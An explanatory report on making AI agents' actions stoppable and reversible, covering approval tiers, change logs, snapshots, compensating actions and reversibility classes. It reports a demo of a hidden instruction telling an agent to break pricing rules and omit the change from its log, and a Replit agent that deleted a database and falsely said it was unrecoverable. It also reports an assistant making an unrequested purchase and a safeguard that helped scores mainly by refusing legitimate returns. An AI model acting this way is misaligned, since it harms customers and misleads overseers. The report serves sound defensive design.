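# One-action rollback and manual kill switches as conditions for letting an AI agent act on its own

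## What do rollback, kill switch and autonomous operation mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools, which lets it change things outside a conversation. For example, a chatbot can only suggest a better headline for a web page, but an agent with access to the site can add it to the page. Companies now give agents this kind of access to live websites, advertising accounts, databases and customer records. One rule, put forward mostly by software vendors, is that an agent may act without prior approval only if a person can stop it manually and can reverse its changes in one action, without help from the vendor's support staff.

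Suppose a marketing agency manages the website of a firm that rents out power tools. Overnight, an agent shortens 400 of the site's page titles, which search engines usually show as the clickable heading of a result. It drops the word "rental" from each, so the firm now appears to sell tools. Bhan, in *Agentic Marketing for Agencies*, describes a real product that works this way, sold by his own company, Search Atlas. It reads a client's search data and applies fixes directly to titles, headings and links. The scale of the example comes from *Human-in-the-Loop AI Marketing*, where Bhan (2026) contrasts a single bad title with the same flawed logic applied to 400 pages overnight.

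Autonomous operation means that the agent makes a given type of change live without a person approving that change first, as happened with the 400 titles. If the titles had waited in a list until the account manager accepted or rejected them, the list would have been an approval gate. The account manager is an agency operator, someone who works inside clients' accounts. The blast radius of a mistake is how many people, records, accounts or systems it can affect, in this case 400 pages and whoever searched for them.

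*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement, and treats it as something a designer can choose independently of the agent's capability. A designer can require approval for a very capable agent's actions or let a mediocre agent act without it.

In the morning the account manager wants the old titles back. A rollback returns what the agent changed to its earlier state. It needs the old values, which can come from a change log or a snapshot. A change log records each change with its old value, new value, time, author and trigger. A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole system at one moment. Bhan compares a log without a working undo to a diary, "useful for reading but not for fixing anything". A rollback is one-action if an authorised user can start it with a single command, without manual reconstruction or help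 from the vendor.

Some effects can't be rolled back because there is no earlier state to restore. If a customer who needed a rental saw a shop and went elsewhere overnight, the lost business is residue, the harm that remains after a rollback has fully succeeded. The nearest thing to rolling back a mistaken charge is a refund. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased.

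### Stopping the agent, reversing its changes, resetting the agent

A kill switch stops an agent from acting further. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes it as a control in the infrastructure that immediately removes the agent's access to databases, workflows and other systems. The control sits outside the AI's reasoning so that the agent cannot override it. Fortune (2026) reported a stage demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which a simulated alert flagged a hidden instruction that told an agent to ignore pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions.

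That button would not correct an order that had already gone out at $1 shipping. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* likewise notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and that halting further edits to customer records does not correct the edits already made. In the tool-rental case, using the kill switch after 400 pages would protect page 401 but would not fix the first 400.

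"Kill switch" also has a political meaning. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. The account manager only needs a way to stop one agent on one client's site.

"Rollback" is the more ambiguous term, because vendors also use it for returning the agent itself to an earlier version. At DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts agents for its customers, the customer picks an earlier version from a list, and the control panel compares that version's settings (its instructions, search rules and knowledge bases) with the current ones. A click then deploys the old version and archives the new one. DigitalOcean describes no step that undoes what the agent did while the archived version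 was running, so those changes probably stay in place. For the tool-rental firm, a version rollback might prevent another bad batch tomorrow night, but the website would still offer tools for sale this morning.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that a rollback can undo an agent's changes without resetting the agent. Its file rewind restores files on disk to an earlier state but, as Anthropic notes, leaves the conversation history intact, so the instruction that led to a bad edit may remain and lead to it again. A rollback also can't undo changes it hasn't recorded, and Anthropic warns that the rewind does not track files the agent modified through shell commands, which are typed instructions that act directly on a computer's operating system.

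Even careful writers use "rollback" for several things. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend making an agent's actions reversible after a task, using "rollback mechanisms" to return a system to known-good behaviour, and rolling back an agent's autonomy and access after failures. Only the first would restore a page title the agent had changed. In *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*, Cassidy, who works for the recovery software vendor Rubrik, lists restoring the agent and undoing its changes as alternatives. A buyer who hears that a product "supports rollback" learns very little until the vendor specifies what it restores.

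### Exposure time

How much a wrong change costs depends heavily on how long it stays live. Exposure time is the time from a wrong change to its repair, and it has three parts:

exposure time = time to notice + time to stop + time to restore

Suppose the agent writes its first wrong title at 1 a.m. and the account manager notices eight hours later, at 9 a.m. She stops the agent in a minute. Bhan estimates that one bad title takes five minutes to fix, so repairing 400 by hand would take a little over 33 hours of unbroken work. Exposure time, counted until the last title is right, would be about 41 hours. A one-action rollback that finishes in a few minutes would cut it to just over eight.

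This large gain comes entirely from the restoring part. If the account manager had to ask the vendor to run the restore, her wait in the support queue, which a customer cannot shorten alone, would also count as restoring time.

The kill switch shortens the time to stop. It also limits the blast radius, which the formula doesn't show, because the agent can add new mistakes while it runs. Stopping should come before restoring, or the agent may overwrite the titles that someone has just put back. etg24's *Rollback*, a page of vendor documentation, follows this order: spot the problem, find the change in the log, disable the agent's key, then roll back the data.

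Neither rollback nor a kill switch shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, which accounts for all eight of the remaining hours in the worked example. That time can be much longer. Bhan himself describes an agent with a misconfigured brand profile that spends months optimising for the wrong audience before anyone notices. After a delay of months, it hardly matters whether the restore takes a minute or a day. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the cybersecurity company Mitiga calls a newly launched kill switch a brake, and adds that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Parnes, too, works for a security vendor, but the point doesn't depend on his authority.

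Noticing an error late can also make it impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when the ticket can no longer be refunded.

The time it takes to restore a system includes the time it takes to find out that a restore is possible, and the agent that caused the damage is a poor source on that. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts how, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that restoring it was impossible. That was false, and saved checkpoints brought the data back. Replit afterwards made the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

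### The four approval tiers

Search Atlas published a scale of four approval tiers in July 2026. Bhan proposes that teams assign a tier to each type of work, rather than to the whole agent, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo. The page-title column below applies his definitions to the tool-rental site.

| Tier | What the agent does | What a person does | Page titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft-only | Writes drafts and touches nothing live | Edits and publishes the final version | A document of possible titles |
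| 2. Recommend-only | Ranks suggestions and gives reasons | Decides which to act on, and in what order | A list of pages losing rankings, with a suggested title for each |
| 3. Approve-to-publish | Prepares a finished change, ready to go live | Clicks to publish or reject | New titles waiting in the site's editing system |
| 4. Auto-deploy-with-rollback | Makes the change live within preset limits and logs it | Reverses it afterwards if it is wrong | 400 new titles by morning |

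Only tier 4 is autonomous operation, because in the first three tiers nothing reaches the site until a person acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead classifies autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Approver corresponds fairly well to tier 3. Observer is the closest match for tier 4, though a person with a working rollback can also undo the agent's actions.

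The fourth tier's name seems to overstate the importance of rollback, because Bhan also requires limits set in advance, such as a budget ceiling, a list of eligible page types or a maximum number of changes a day. A cap of 20 titles a night would have left 380 of the 400 pages unchanged by morning, even without rollback.

Search Atlas is also not quite consistent about how much of its own product runs at tier 4. Bhan places routine metadata fixes across thousands of pages in that tier. Yet *Agentic Marketing for Enterprise* (Bhan, 2026), published the same day as his tier article, describes a loop in which a person reviews each change before it ships and nothing goes live unseen. In the tier article, Bhan tries to reconcile the two by saying that nothing ships unseen "at the account level", because the limits and logging exist before the agent starts, but this is a weaker claim than saying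 that a person reviews each change.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than the marketing products. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed post-facto validation, in which the agent acts and a person then judges the result instead of vetting the plan. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find an outcome easier to check than the code or steps that produce it. To make this approach tolerable, they want an undo wherever one is possible and damage confinement where it is not, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. They concede that acting first is not always preferable. Tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but with an audit report one might prefer to check the process. The paper presents a design and a prototype, but does not test whether people catch more errors this way. Patil and colleagues also require less than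 the later rule does, since they accept confinement in place of undo.

The stricter wording comes from vendors. Bhan's tier article requires that a rollback "restore the prior state in one action". His enterprise article lists five criteria for choosing a supplier, one of which is whether the customer can reverse any autonomous change "without a support ticket", and how long that takes in practice. Bhan founded Search Atlas, which sells a product with a change log and a rollback, so he is recommending a test that he expects his own product to pass. The etg24 documentation uses nearly the same phrase to promote its platform. The test may still be a good one, but the vendors' commercial interest in it is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

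Gigabit, an agency, sorts an agent's actions by asking "Can you undo it in one step, at low cost?" The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion piece, argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy a company gives its agents. In an ICAEW article, Ciaran Cosgrave, who runs the AI consultancy Nearform, wants to be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions as soon as something looks wrong. CIR Magazine reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can "pull the plug".

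The six national agencies only partly support the vendors' rule. They want agents to be interruptible during a task and their actions to be reversible afterwards, but they list both controls alongside mandatory human approval for decision-making steps. The vendors' rule lets the controls replace that approval. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

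As a condition for autonomous operation, the rule amounts to three separate claims:

1. Rollback must take one action.
2. Rollback must not depend on the vendor's support staff.
3. A person must be able to stop the agent by hand.

A product can satisfy any one of these and fail the others. If the vendor's engineer can restore all 400 titles with one command, but the customer has to wait in a support queue first, the product meets the first and fails the second. A product that lets an account manager copy the old titles back from a log, but only one at a time, has the reverse problem. Either product may also lack a stop control, in which case the agent can start again the next night.

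The claims are also less precise than they look. "A person" could be the agency operator, the client or the vendor, and IT Brew notes that it is unclear who gets to use the kill switch when the AI comes embedded in a company's software. The meaning of "one action" depends on how much the action covers. Bhan describes a brand whose agent applies one flawed template to 400 locations. If the platform can roll back only one location at a time, undoing the error takes 400 actions, even though each rollback takes only one.

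## How does one action restore what an agent changed?

One command can restore 400 page titles only if software prepared for it before the agent changed them. The software might have logged each old title, copied the whole site, or defined an action that offsets each change. The same undo button can trigger any of these methods, but their effects on work people have done on the site since the agent's changes are very different.

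### Restoring old values from a log

Before each change, the software reads the current title and saves it in the change log, together with the new title, the page's address and an identifier for the task. It then writes the new title to the site. To undo the task, it finds every entry with that identifier and writes the old titles back, starting with the newest entry.

If the agent changed a page twice, the rollback has to undo the newer change first. Suppose the agent shortened a page's title from "Drill Rental Leeds" to "Drills Leeds" and then to "Drills". The log has two entries for that page, with the old values "Drill Rental Leeds" and "Drills Leeds". Working backwards through them ends on the original title, while working forwards would restore the original and then overwrite it with "Drills Leeds".

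*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to cloud computing. It describes a group of AI agents, also called STRATUS, that repair failing online services without human help. The system records the earlier state of each resource the agents alter and keeps these records in order. An "undo agent" then restores the earlier states one by one, working back from the most recent. The undo agent works mechanically, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is "arguably not intelligent". This is probably an advantage, because a recovery should not depend on a language model improvising.

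A log should store old values rather than instructions for reversing a change. If an agent raises a £100 advertising budget by 10%, to £110, lowering it by 10% gives £99. Writing back the saved figure restores the original £100.

### Restoring a snapshot

Suppose the hosting software takes a snapshot of the site's files and database at 12:55 a.m., five minutes before the agent starts. Restoring the snapshot replaces the current files and database with the saved copies. This undoes all the agent's changes to them, including any that bypassed the log, so nobody has to know which pages the agent touched. It also erases any other changes made to them after 12:55.

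Taking snapshots more often reduces this loss. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the agent's language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains only the changes to files in the agent's workspace, plus the agent's context, which is the instructions and results the model works from. A rewind reverts modified files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones.

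One of their test cases shows how much the choice of restore point matters. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote those six files. One version of the agent went back to the beginning after each failure. This recovered the six files but threw away the finished repairs, and in 26 restarts the agent never met all ten of the task's requirements. Another version went back to the checkpoint just before the cataloguing step. It kept the repairs, corrected the setting and met all ten requirements.

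### Running compensating actions in reverse order

Some changes have no old value to restore. A hotel booking, for instance, exists in the hotel's system, and the usual way to reverse it is to cancel it.

The standard method for a series of such steps comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that shorter transactions could run in between instead of waiting for the long one to finish. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

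Call the steps T1, T2, T3 and so on, and their compensating actions C1, C2, C3. If the fourth step fails, the system runs:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

T4 needs no compensation because each step either takes full effect or has none. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to AI agents and illustrates it with a trip. The agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. Reverse order makes sense because later bookings depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

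In a saga, a failed step triggers the compensation. An account manager usually presses undo after every step has succeeded, so the compensation has to cover all of them. The undo also comes later, and because each step takes effect immediately, other people may already have seen the result and acted on it.

Compensating for a failure does not always restore the original state, although Chang and Geng describe the outcome that way. In their own example, cancelling the flight incurs a fee, so the traveller ends up with no trip and less money. Some actions cannot be offset at all.

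### Undoing 400 titles after a person has edited 12 of them

In the tool-rental example, the site takes nine bookings overnight. At 8 a.m., a colleague adds a bank-holiday offer to 12 of the 400 titles. The account manager notices the damage at 9 a.m., stops the agent, and presses undo at 9:05.

If the button restores the full 12:55 snapshot, it brings back all 400 old titles but erases the colleague's 12 edits. If the site keeps bookings in the same database, it also erases the nine bookings, though those customers will still come for their drills.

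An undo that writes every old title back from the log would not affect the bookings, but it would overwrite the 12 edits. To preserve those edits, the undo must compare each page's title before the agent's change, the title the agent wrote and the title that is live now.

| Live title | Likely explanation | What the undo does | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the agent's title | Nobody has edited it since | Restores the old title | 388 |
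| Matches the old title | Someone has already put it back | Nothing | 0 |
| Matches neither | Someone has edited it since | Leaves it alone and reports a conflict | 12 |

Software can't safely settle the 12 conflicts by itself, because the colleague's version may be right on one page and wrong on another. One live title might be "Drills Leeds – Bank Holiday Offer", which builds on the agent's mistake. Another might be "Drill Hire Leeds – Bank Holiday Offer", because the colleague noticed the mistake on that page and fixed it. A useful conflict report therefore lists all three titles for each page, with the last editor's name and the time of the edit. The account manager can then pick one or write a fourth, such as "Drill Rental Leeds – Bank Holiday Offer".

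Bhan estimates five minutes a title, so resolving the conflicts would take her an hour. It still seems reasonable to call this a one-action rollback, because the single command repaired everything that only the agent had touched. If the undo could not start until someone had resolved the conflicts, 388 wrong titles would stay online for another hour.

Comparing revision numbers is safer than comparing the text of titles, provided the site assigns a new number at every save. The colleague might have approved one of the agent's titles and saved it unchanged. The text would still match the agent's version, so an undo that compared only text would reverse a person's decision. The undo also has to check and write each title in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, someone could save an edit just after the check, and the undo would overwrite it.

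STRATUS avoids conflicts with a lock that lets only one of its agents change the system at a time. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous writers as a limitation. An agency can't easily use such a lock, since the client's staff, other agencies and scheduled software may all edit the same site.

Conflicts can also arise between the agent's own changes. If it copied the shortened titles into the site's menu, restoring only the original titles would leave the shortened ones in the menu. SagaLLM keeps a graph of which operations depend on which others, and uses it after a failure to find what else needs compensation. A simpler system could log the title and menu changes under the same task identifier and restore them together.

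### When the earlier state is also faulty

The old titles have been correct so far, but a rollback can make things worse if the earlier state contains a fault or if something around it has since changed.

This happened at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, on 1 August 2012, though no AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new code on the servers that routed its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier but had never deleted it. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, its old code started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it did not detect that enough had already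 gone through.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The rollback did restore all seven to their earlier state, but that state included Power Peg and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to those servers too. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

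The old code had been harmless only as long as nobody sent it that flag. A website can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer sees the broken titles at 8:30 and changes the site's template to add "Rental" to the end of every title. Undoing the agent's changes at 9:05 would then produce "Drill Rental Leeds Rental" and 387 similar titles. The account manager should either reverse the template change too or leave both changes in place.

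*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes rolling back to the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. A later checkpoint recreates the problem, and an earlier one discards good work. In the title example, a snapshot from 3 a.m. would be too late because it already contains some of the bad titles.

The rule requires a diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues get from a language model that reviews the agent's steps. Their full recovery method, which also decides when to roll back and what the agent should remember, raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. The rule helps less when the cause is old. If someone misconfigured the agent's brand profile months ago, the latest good snapshot is also months old, and using the log to undo selected changes would probably be better.

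### What a usable rollback needs

The title example and the Knight case suggest seven requirements for a rollback that an agency could rely on.

1. The software must save the old value before it writes the new one. If it wrote first and then crashed, the old title would be gone. If it can't save the old value, it shouldn't make the change.

2. It must group changes by task. Otherwise the account manager would have to select the 400 entries by time, and she might sweep up another agent's work along with them.

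3. She must be able to undo the whole task or a single change. The firm may sell a few items outright, such as gloves and drill bits, and the agent's titles for those pages may be fine.

4. The undo must be safe to run again after an interruption. Suppose the connection drops when it has restored 250 of the 388 titles. On a second run, those 250 match their old values, so the software skips them and restores the other 138. Compensating actions need more care here. Issuing the same refund twice costs real money, so the system must keep a record of which ones it has already run.

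5. The software must check that the earlier state has actually returned. A site can accept a corrected title and still show visitors a stored copy of the old page. The undo should therefore read the live pages again and compare them with the log. After Knight, it seems wise to check that the site as a whole works properly too.

6. The log and snapshots must be in storage that the agent can't alter or delete, since agents have destroyed backups along with live data in real incidents. The agent shouldn't be in charge of writing the log either. In ServiceNow's stage demonstration, the hidden instruction told the agent to leave its price change out. AgentRewind handles this better, because it records changes from a layer between the agent and its environment.

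7. Someone must rehearse the rollback regularly, preferably on a copy of the site with a few human edits mixed in. A rehearsal can reveal an expired password, a log that goes back only 30 days or a restore that takes three hours instead of three minutes.

STRATUS adds a stricter condition by forbidding the agent from taking any action that cannot be undone. Its software either rejects such an action or converts it into a recoverable one. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

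### How well do these systems work?

Rollback has received little attention in research on AI agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other records between sessions. Of these, 269 involved retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what it cost.

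Ding and colleagues call these numbers scoping estimates. They searched specifically for rollback and related subjects, so the low count probably isn't due to looking in the wrong places. But they surveyed research literature, so the count doesn't measure how many commercial products have a working undo.

The 27 works also cover three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a mistaken fact about a customer. Workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped partway through. External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. Ding and colleagues think this last kind is even rarer than the total suggests. The account manager needs this kind, though restoring a page title is much easier than reversing a payment.

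In AgentRewind, which appeared in August 2026, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row and retried each one in two ways. Agents recovered in 8% of cases when they carried on from where they were stuck, and in 30% when they could rewind. Across the 82 engineering tasks in the team's own benchmark, rewinding raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%.

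Results on that benchmark may overstate how much the method helps, since many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team built, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

An undo that restores only the agent's context or only its files may help little or even do harm. When Zhuang and colleagues switched off parts of their system so that it rewound the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, from 62.2% with no rewinding, presumably because the agent was working from a false picture of its files. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, barely better than no rewinding. Claude Code's file rewind, which leaves the conversation intact, may have a similar weakness. The account manager should therefore correct the agent's instructions as well as the titles before she lets it run again.

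AgentRewind couldn't have helped her with the titles, because it restores only files in the agent's workspace, and a client's live website is outside that workspace. It also needs an external check to detect when the work has gone wrong.

STRATUS has a similar dependence, because it decides automatically whether to undo. It gives the system a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. An agent can run up to 20 commands as one transaction. If the score is higher after the transaction than before it, the undo agent reverses all the changes; otherwise they stay. In one illustration, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

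Chen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the severity between transactions never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes a perfect undo, which they admit is difficult in practice. It also does not cover what happens during a transaction, when people using the service could still suffer the effects of a score of 30.

On two benchmarks of cloud repair problems, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't measure how much the undo contributed, although Chen and colleagues consider the undo key to solving the harder problems. STRATUS would keep the 400 bad titles, because they set off no alerts and break no machines and so would pass the severity test.

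Evidence for compensating actions is weaker. Chang and Geng tried SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, such as getting friends to a wedding on time after an accident near the airport. When the traffic alert arrived, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which the driver had not yet set off, although he had already reached the airport. SagaLLM guards against this by recording completed actions outside the model. The design is sensible, but the paper supports it with worked examples and gives no success rates. The problems also involve timetables rather than live bookings that someone would have to cancel.

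In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation method in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They ran six models in each industry. Compared with agents that had no safeguard, the average task score was higher in seven of the 18 combinations of model and industry and lower in 11. They warn that their version isn't a validated reproduction of SagaLLM and that task scores don't measure prevented harm. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that adding compensating actions will make an agent better at its job.

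In August 2025 the recovery software vendor Rubrik announced a commercial product called Agent Rewind, which is unrelated to the research system with nearly the same name. According to Rubrik, it traces an agent's changes back to the prompts, plans and tools behind them, then uses the company's backup platform to restore the affected files, databases, settings or code repositories. If it works as described, it combines a log's record of what changed with the wider coverage of a snapshot. A buyer could test Rubrik's claims fairly easily by having an agent change 400 titles on a copy of a site, editing 12 by hand and pressing undo.

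## Which agent changes can a rollback not undo?

A deleted file is easy to restore if someone has kept a copy, but otherwise the deletion is final. The agent uses the same tool and command in both cases, so whether a rollback will work depends on the environment as well as the tool.

Even closing a browser tab may not be fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the contents of a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. If an agent closes the tab containing a client's half-written blog post, the draft might be recoverable or might be lost, depending on the browser and the editor.

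Whether an action can be undone also depends on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page usually changes nothing. But if the agent has just read a client's customer list, the web address it requests could carry some of that data to an outsider, and nobody can take it back. Waghmare and Sufi's software classes such a request as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. On recorded runs from earlier safety tests, it would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval only for changes. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests this way.

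### Classes of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but another action can leave things in an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a booking and pays a fee. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only compensation that costs too much.

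Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A log or copy contains the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the agent can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The main addition is R3, which covers changes that require another person, an outside process or open-ended effort to recover from. If an agency can restore a client's site only by asking the vendor's engineers, the change belongs in R3, even if the engineers need to run just one command.

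POLAR, the safeguard that Kang and colleagues built, checks an action before it happens and blocks it if it seems unlikely to be reversible. Its five tiers match the other two schemes fairly well.

| Situation | Four classes | R0 to R4 | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Idempotent | R0 | No tier |
| An exact undo exists | Reversible | R1 | Tier 1, or tier 2 if the undo works only under some condition |
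| A further action offsets the change at a known cost | Compensable | R2 | Tier 3 |
| Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3 | No separate tier |
| Nothing restores or offsets the change | Irreversible | R4 | Tier 4 |
| The agent emails an outsider | Compensable | R4 | Tier 5 |

Zhai and colleagues classify email as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible because the recipients have already read it. A correction repairs most of the damage when an email gives the wrong opening time, but it does nothing for a client whose customer list was emailed to a competitor. The irreversible label seems safer for a decision made in advance, since software can't easily predict which kind of email the agent will send.

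### Rating a whole task

An agent usually makes many changes, so two of the papers also rate tasks or sequences of actions. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task as:

ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose the tool-rental firm's agent has eight tools. Three read data; three edit titles, headings and links; one sends email; and one makes payments. Its ratio is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If the agency adds eight more tools for reading reports, the ratio rises to 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875, even though sent emails still can't be undone. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, and it assigns each tool one class regardless of the setting. It describes a toolset reasonably well but is a poor test of whether a particular change is safe.

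POLAR scores each step from 0 to 1. A person writes an entry for each tool in advance and gives each entry a weight, *w*, that reflects their confidence in it.

| Tier | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| 1. Another action reverses it exactly | *w* |
| 2. It is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3. Another action compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
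| 4. It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| 5. It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the agent changes a title, which scores 1, and books an advertising slot that the firm can cancel for a 10% fee. With a weight of 0.95, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so the sequence passes. If the agent also emails the firm's customers, the score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks the sequence.

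Using the minimum score is sensible, because the average for 400 title changes and one email would be above 0.99 despite the email. But the minimum doesn't reflect the number of changes, so changing 400 titles scores the same as changing one. The scores are also less precise than they look, because people choose the weights by hand.

### Do the ratings help?

Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt when a user changes their mind, since even a better model can't unsend an email. They tested this on simulated tasks such as event planning, where the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It then undoes or compensates for everything from that point on and keeps the earlier work.

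The method's results scored almost as high as those from undoing everything and starting again, averaging 3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale with a language model as judge. It also discarded far fewer steps per run, 0.78 compared with 11.41.

The evidence that reversibility itself limits quality is weaker. The method's average score was 3.70 when the ratio was 1 and 2.92 when it was 0.25, which fits the theory. But the scores by ratio don't match the overall averages. One comparison method, which added the new request without undoing anything, had an overall average of 2.78. It also scored 2.78 at one ratio and higher at the other three, so the overall average and the scores by ratio can't both be right if they cover the same runs. The tools were also simulated, so no invitations went to real guests.

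In simulated customer service, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. It did best with airline bookings, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models scored lower in retail, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed tiers until POLAR couldn't find an acceptable undo for any change, so it refused nearly all of them. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. POLAR never carries out the undos it proposes, so the tests don't measure whether they would work.

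### What returns after a marketing change

Marketing work includes nearly every class of change. In the table below, negative keywords are search terms for which the firm's ads should not appear, and a bid strategy is an automated way to decide how much to offer for each ad placement.

| Change | What returns | What does not | How soon the harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page metadata, such as titles | The old text on the site, and later in search results | Customers who saw the wrong title and went elsewhere | Hours to weeks, as search engines revisit the pages |
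| Negative keywords | The old list | Bookings lost to a wrongly blocked term, or money spent on a wrongly unblocked one | Spending changes within a day, but missed bookings can take weeks to notice |
| Bid strategy | The old strategy and targets | Money spent in the meantime and, for a while, stable results | Days to weeks |
| Budget | The old figure | Money already spent, or bookings missed if the budget was too low | Within hours |
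| Sent email | Nothing that the recipients have received | Their attention, and perhaps their trust | Minutes to days |
| Published price | The old price on the page | Orders placed at the wrong price, or the goodwill lost by refusing them | At the first order if too low, perhaps weeks later if too high |
| Public statement | The page or post as it was | Whatever people have read, copied or reported | Minutes, or whenever someone notices it |

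A rollback can restore a setting that the firm controls, but it can't reverse what other people did while the setting was wrong.

Changes that are easy to reverse can still be expensive if the harm shows late. PPC Land's *Google's smart bidding secrets* (2026) reports that, in complex sales, 7 to 21 days can pass between an ad click and the sale the advertiser credits to it. A bad bid strategy could run for most of that time before the problem shows in the sales figures. A mistaken email to all of a firm's customers is much harder to take back, but the firm will probably learn of the mistake from a complaint within the hour.

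### Does changing a bid strategy or budget restart a learning period?

Advertisers often warn that these changes restart a "learning period" in which results are unstable. If so, undoing a change might start another learning period. Dotidot's *Google Ads learning period*, a software vendor's blog post, lists bid strategy changes and budget changes of more than about 20% among the triggers.

Google's documentation supports the claim about bid strategies. *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives three reasons for a "Learning" status: someone created or reactivated the strategy, changed one of its settings, or added or removed campaigns, ad groups or keywords. Calibration can take up to about 50 conversions (bookings or whatever else the advertiser counts as success) or three conversion cycles, each the time from a click to a conversion. Google's *About bid strategy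 statuses*, which covers Search Ads 360, counts a changed target as a change of setting.

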